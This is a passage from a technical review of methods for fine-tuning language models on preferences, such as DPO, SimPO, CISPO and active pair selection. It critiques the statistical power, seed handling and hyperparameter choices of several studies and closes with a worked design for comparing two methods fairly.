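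These calculations account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The training runs were used to explore different settings, and the paper reports no spread across seeds, so the evidence comes from one trained model per method and task.

The paper uses 200 prompts to achieve 80 per cent power but doesn't state the effect size this assumes. By the formula for a single win rate, 200 prompts are enough to detect a win rate of about 60 per cent against the starting model. Judge error makes detection harder. Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70 per cent. If the judge erred equally often in both directions, even a model whose responses were always better would have an expected win rate of only 70 per cent. GRPO's win rate of 75 per cent suggests that the errors are uneven, unless it exceeded 70 per cent by chance.

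Giving every method the same hyperparameter search can still favour some of them. Most algorithms did best on TL;DR at a learning rate of 0.0000001, the lowest in the stated grid, so a lower one might have changed the ranking. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that tuning one algorithm in depth might give better results than their broad survey. They also warn that some models earned high rewards after collapsing into repetition, and one sample summary is just a single word fragment repeated.

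### Twenty versions of DPO

Li instead left each method untuned, at what the study calls its published defaults. The study comprised about 240 runs and 235 GPU-hours, and cost roughly 705 dollars. In its largest part, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds each, and tested the models on GSM8K. That test consists of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the results are not evidence about human preferences.

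| | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.60 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.80 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.45 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.75 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.11 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.43 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.8% | 4.31 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.13 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
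| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.12 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The other ten variants averaged between 46.8 and 52.2 per cent. After Bonferroni correction, no variant was significantly better than DPO and only SimPO was significantly worse. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false findings, gives the same result.

Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. Plain DPO is a sensible default if nothing has clearly beaten it, but the experiment was too small to show that the choice of loss matters so little. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points, five seeds give 80 per cent power only for differences of at least 4.6 points before correction and 7.7 after it. A variant that was truly five points better would probably not have reached significance after correction.

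The power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is 20 per cent in a single test and about 2 per cent at the corrected threshold, whereas the paper gives 80 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent would take 26 seeds per method without the correction and 49 with it. The paper also equates 0.8 standard deviations with one point, but one point is only 0.44 standard deviations for DPO.

Confidence intervals show how uncertain these differences are. The 95 per cent interval for ORPO's lead runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points, and adjusting for 19 comparisons widens it to about −2 to +10. The hinge loss has almost the same average as DPO, but the uncorrected interval for their difference still runs from −3.3 to +3.5. Li would have needed about 41 seeds per method to show that the two were equal to within one point, even if their averages were identical.

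These intervals may still be too narrow. Because of the ignored-seed fault, the 12 methods with identical final losses may each have only one distinct training run instead of five, and Li's corrected reruns did not cover every variant.

Li argues that using defaults is realistic because many practitioners do the same, and that tuning every variant would multiply the number of runs. Li also argues that tuning is unlikely to overturn such a broad null result, citing ORPO's effect of more than two standard deviations. But when an effect that large still fails the test, it is a sign of low power and does not support the claim that the variants are equal.

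Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues found a large difference between losses on the same benchmark, GSM8K. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, they trained one model on the same data with six offline losses. DPO scored 93.5 per cent, and the others, which included supervised fine-tuning and an offline form of GRPO, scored 87 to 88. That gap is about five standard errors if the choice of questions is the only source of uncertainty, but variation between training runs would add more uncertainty. The other five losses are not variants of DPO, so the result does not directly contradict Li's table. It does conflict with the advice to prefer supervised fine-tuning to preference methods in small models, unless the better choice depends on the model and data.

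### SimPO's settings

SimPO's deficit is Li's only significant result, and it may come from the settings. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, $\beta$ scales the gap between the two averages, and $\gamma$ is a target for the scaled gap. The method's inventors, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, report good results with a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. PyTorch's implementation has a default $\beta$ of 2.0, and *Dr. SoW* searched values of 10 and 18.

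Li's SimPO configuration lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, which are not the published defaults. The study also used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO and IPO. That is a common value for the penalty in DPO, but $\beta$ has a different role in SimPO.

The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is the gap in log-probability per token that the loss aims for. With a $\beta$ of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1, the target is 0.5, so the chosen response's tokens should on average be 1.6 times as probable as the rejected one's. With Li's settings the target is 5, or 148 times as probable, which is hardly attainable. This changes which pairs drive training. The weight of a pair in each update is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma-\beta g)$, where $g$ is its current gap per token:

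| Gap per token | $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (wrong order) | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 (well separated) | 0.12 | 0.59 |

With the recommended settings, training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. With Li's settings, it gives almost as much weight to pairs whose scores are already far apart. *ξ-DPO* (2026) attributes SimPO's heavy dependence on $\beta$ to this uneven weighting.

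Meng and colleagues found that SimPO outscored DPO on chat benchmarks, by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. They say that tuning is crucial for every offline method they tested, including DPO. Their benchmarks measure something different from GSM8K, so SimPO could still be worse at mathematics when properly tuned. SimPO had the highest score in Li's 7-billion-parameter runs with the same listed settings, so the low $\beta$ is not always harmful. Retraining the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a $\beta$ of 2 would show how much of the 11.5 points is due to the method.

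### A ranking that reversed with model size

Li's most striking finding is that SimPO rises from last to first. The table gives GSM8K accuracy at four model sizes. The first four columns count only correct answers in the required format, while the last also accepts correct numbers in other formats.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
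| Supervised only | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the strict rule, SimPO leads supervised fine-tuning by 9.4 points at 7B. Under the flexible rule, the lead is 0.7 points and SimPO drops to fourth of the five methods. The flexible rule may understate SimPO's accuracy, however. It should normally count at least as many correct answers as the strict rule, but it counted fewer for SimPO, which could happen if the model wrote more numbers after its answer. Even with flexible scoring, SimPO clearly catches up with supervised fine-tuning, going from about 12 points behind at 1.5B to 0.7 ahead at 7B. Whether it overtakes DPO depends on the scoring rule.

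Li recognises that format contributes to the reversal and suggests that methods without a reference model learn formatting more freely. The strict score can be misleading. In the 3B results, supervised fine-tuning raises it from 10.7 to 18 per cent but lowers accuracy under the flexible rule from 62.9 to 44.3 per cent.

The 7B results also lack independent repeats. Li ran two seeds per method before fixing the seed fault, and supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO each produced identical scores on both seeds. Under the strict rule, SimPO leads DPO by two points, or 1.4 standard errors when counting only the variation from the choice of questions. That would be weak evidence even if training never varied.

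The 7B runs also differ from the smaller ones in using LoRA, which trains only an adapter, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated the whole model. The available hardware could not support full training at 7B, so to separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size, Li also ran LoRA at 3B. It made almost no difference there, and Li argues that this makes LoRA an unlikely cause. But two of the three LoRA scores at 3B match the original full-training scores to the second decimal, 18.04 for supervised fine-tuning and 6.90 for SimPO. Two different procedures would rarely agree so exactly, so it is worth checking whether the LoRA setting took effect.

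Li also reports that the ranking changes on MATH, a harder test of 5,000 problems, where 1.5B models trained with five methods scored between 26.5 and 27.0 per cent. The standard error of each score is 0.6 points, larger than the whole spread, so these scores don't establish a new order. Their similarity is more informative, because the models differ by almost 20 points on the test they trained for but probably by less than two on MATH.

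The paper's stated limitations include its single model family, synthetic preferences and use of the most probable answer instead of sampling. Li argues that the findings are robust because they are consistent across model sizes, tasks and corrected reruns. The reruns support the ranking at 1.5B, but they don't cover 7B, where the reversal occurs.

### The same loss, preferred in one study and broken in another

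CISPO is a variant of GRPO. It multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, capped so that no token has too much influence. Khatri and colleagues chose it for their final recipe because it reached a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO's loss in their early tests, and its performance changed little when they varied the cap. In Li's runs, models trained with CISPO scored 0.15 per cent at 0.5B and 5.2 per cent at 1.5B, far below the untrained models.

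| | Khatri and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8B | 0.5B and 1.5B |
| Limits on the ratio | 0 to a cap of 4, 5 or 8 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Responses per prompt | 16 | 4 |
| Responses per update | 768 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| Precision of the last layer | 32-bit | 16-bit mixed |

The two versions of CISPO may not be the same algorithm. Khatri and colleagues define it token by token, while Li describes it as a "sentence-level GRPO variant" with limits on each token. In Li's runs, 73 to 85 per cent of ratios hit the limits, and the KL divergence came out as an invalid number. Computing the ratios over whole responses could explain why so many hit the limits. If each of 200 tokens becomes just 0.1 per cent more probable, the whole response becomes 22 per cent more probable, and its ratio of 1.22 exceeds the limit of 1.2. A software error is another possibility.

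GSPO, which uses ratios for whole responses, also did well in one study and badly in the other. It came close to CISPO in Khatri and colleagues' tests, but only after they raised its clipping limits to about 0.004, from the published scale of about 0.0001. Even then, some runs diverged. In Li's tests at 0.5B, the GSPO model barely improved on the untrained one. At 1.5B, Li scored both GSPO and CISPO after the first of three planned epochs.

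Running the same CISPO code with more seeds would have made Li's result more precise, but it would not have made it a fairer test of the method. Before adding seeds, researchers should check that their implementation of a rival method reproduces a published result, and investigate whenever the model it trains does worse than the untrained model.

### Active against random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection of preference pairs for online DPO. Active selection chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margins. Both methods used the same starting models, prompts and number of labels, and both trained for 625 steps. Each combination ran with three seeds.

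On harmlessness, with three small models and four judges, active selection had the higher average win rate in six of the 12 model-judge combinations and random selection in the other six. Three of the 12 combinations show how much the run-to-run spread matters. The intervals in the last column are calculated with Welch's formula.

| Model and judge | Random | Active | Active minus random (95% interval) |
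|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | −18.7 (−21 to −16) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 | +0.6 (−6 to +7) |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | +21.0 (−24 to +66) |

The 18.7-point difference is strong evidence for random selection with that model and judge, while the larger 21-point difference is almost no evidence for active selection. In the middle row, three seeds are too few to rule out a gain or loss of six points, so the lack of a significant difference again doesn't show that the methods perform equally well.

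Active selection may prevent collapse. For Gemma with the Beaver judge, accuracy on general benchmarks changed by −9.6 ± 15.9 points under random selection and +0.1 ± 0.4 under active selection. The random-selection result is consistent with two runs that barely changed and one that lost about 28 points. Similar collapses appear in two other combinations of model and judge under random selection, and in none under active selection. Oh and colleagues regard this as a niche benefit, and with so few runs, the handful of collapses could also be due to chance.

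Win rate alone would not have revealed some of the damage. In one Gemma run with the Beaver judge, the model eventually gave empty responses to all 16 prompts in a check, yet its win rate was above 70 per cent.

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 with random selection, so an equal-compute comparison would favour random selection even more. The overhead would matter less if people supplied the labels, because at 3 dollars per GPU-hour the extra 172 seconds cost 14 cents, much less than a careful human judgement would cost.

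### A worked design for two methods

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether method A produces better chat responses than method B. It writes down the following plan before training anything:

1. Give both methods the same reference model, preference pairs and limit on GPU-hours per run.
2. Draw ten settings at random for each method from ranges fixed in advance, train one model with each, and keep the setting with the best validation score. Use the same checkpoint rule for both methods.
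3. Train ten new models with each method at its chosen setting, using new seeds, and confirm that the seeds change the training batches. Match each A model with one B model before scoring.
4. For each matched pair, have an LLM judge unrelated to the models and data compare their responses to 800 prompts that no other pair uses. Show every comparison in both orders, and count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie.
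5. Use the mean of the ten win rates as the main measure, with ties as half a win, and test it against 50 per cent at the 0.05 level.
6. Repeat the comparison with a judge from another company, and have people label a sample of each method's comparisons. Report these results separately, along with length, empty or repetitive responses, harmful answers and a general benchmark.

There is one main test, so it needs no Bonferroni correction. The second judge is a check on the result and cannot replace the main judge, even if its verdict is more favorable.

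The numbers of runs and prompts determine the smallest difference the design can detect. If retraining either method changes their head-to-head win rate with a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance of one matched pair's win rate is $2^2+2^2$ from training plus about 3.1 from the choice of 800 prompts. The standard deviation is therefore 3.3 points. With ten pairs, the test has 80 per cent power when the true mean win rate is about one standard deviation from 50 per cent. The table gives this distance in points for this and other designs.

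| Matched pairs of runs | 200 prompts each | 800 prompts each | 3,200 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Evaluating 5 pairs of training runs on 3,200 prompts each uses 16,000 prompts in total, as does evaluating 20 pairs on 800 each, but the smallest difference the second design can detect is less than half as large. Once each pair has a few hundred prompts, adding training runs helps more than adding prompts.

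The chosen design can detect a measured win rate as low as 53.3 per cent. This corresponds to a true win rate of 55.5 per cent if the judge is right 80 per cent of the time and errs equally often in each direction. If the training standard deviation is 4 points instead of 2, the smallest detectable difference in the measured win rate rises from 3.3 to 5.9 points. The laboratory can guard against this by calculating the spread after five pairs, without looking at which method is ahead, and adding runs if necessary.

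The cost is moderate for a small model. Li's DPO runs at 7B took about six GPU-hours each, so 40 such runs, including those for tuning, would cost about $720 at $3 per GPU-hour. The main judge's 16,000 verdicts would cost another $16 to $240 at the prices quoted earlier.

Suppose the ten win rates for A are 55, 49, 57, 52, 58, 54, 50, 56, 53 and 51 per cent. The mean is 53.5, the standard deviation is 3.0 and the standard error is 0.96, so $t$ is 3.7 with nine degrees of freedom and the p-value is 0.005. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 51.3 to 55.7 per cent. The laboratory can report that this judge prefers A's responses on this kind of prompt, probably by a small margin.

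If the mean were 51 per cent with the same spread, the interval would run from 48.8 to 53.2. If the laboratory had set a margin of four points in advance, it could report that the methods are equal within that margin. Without that margin, it could say only that A's win rate is probably no higher than about 53 per cent.
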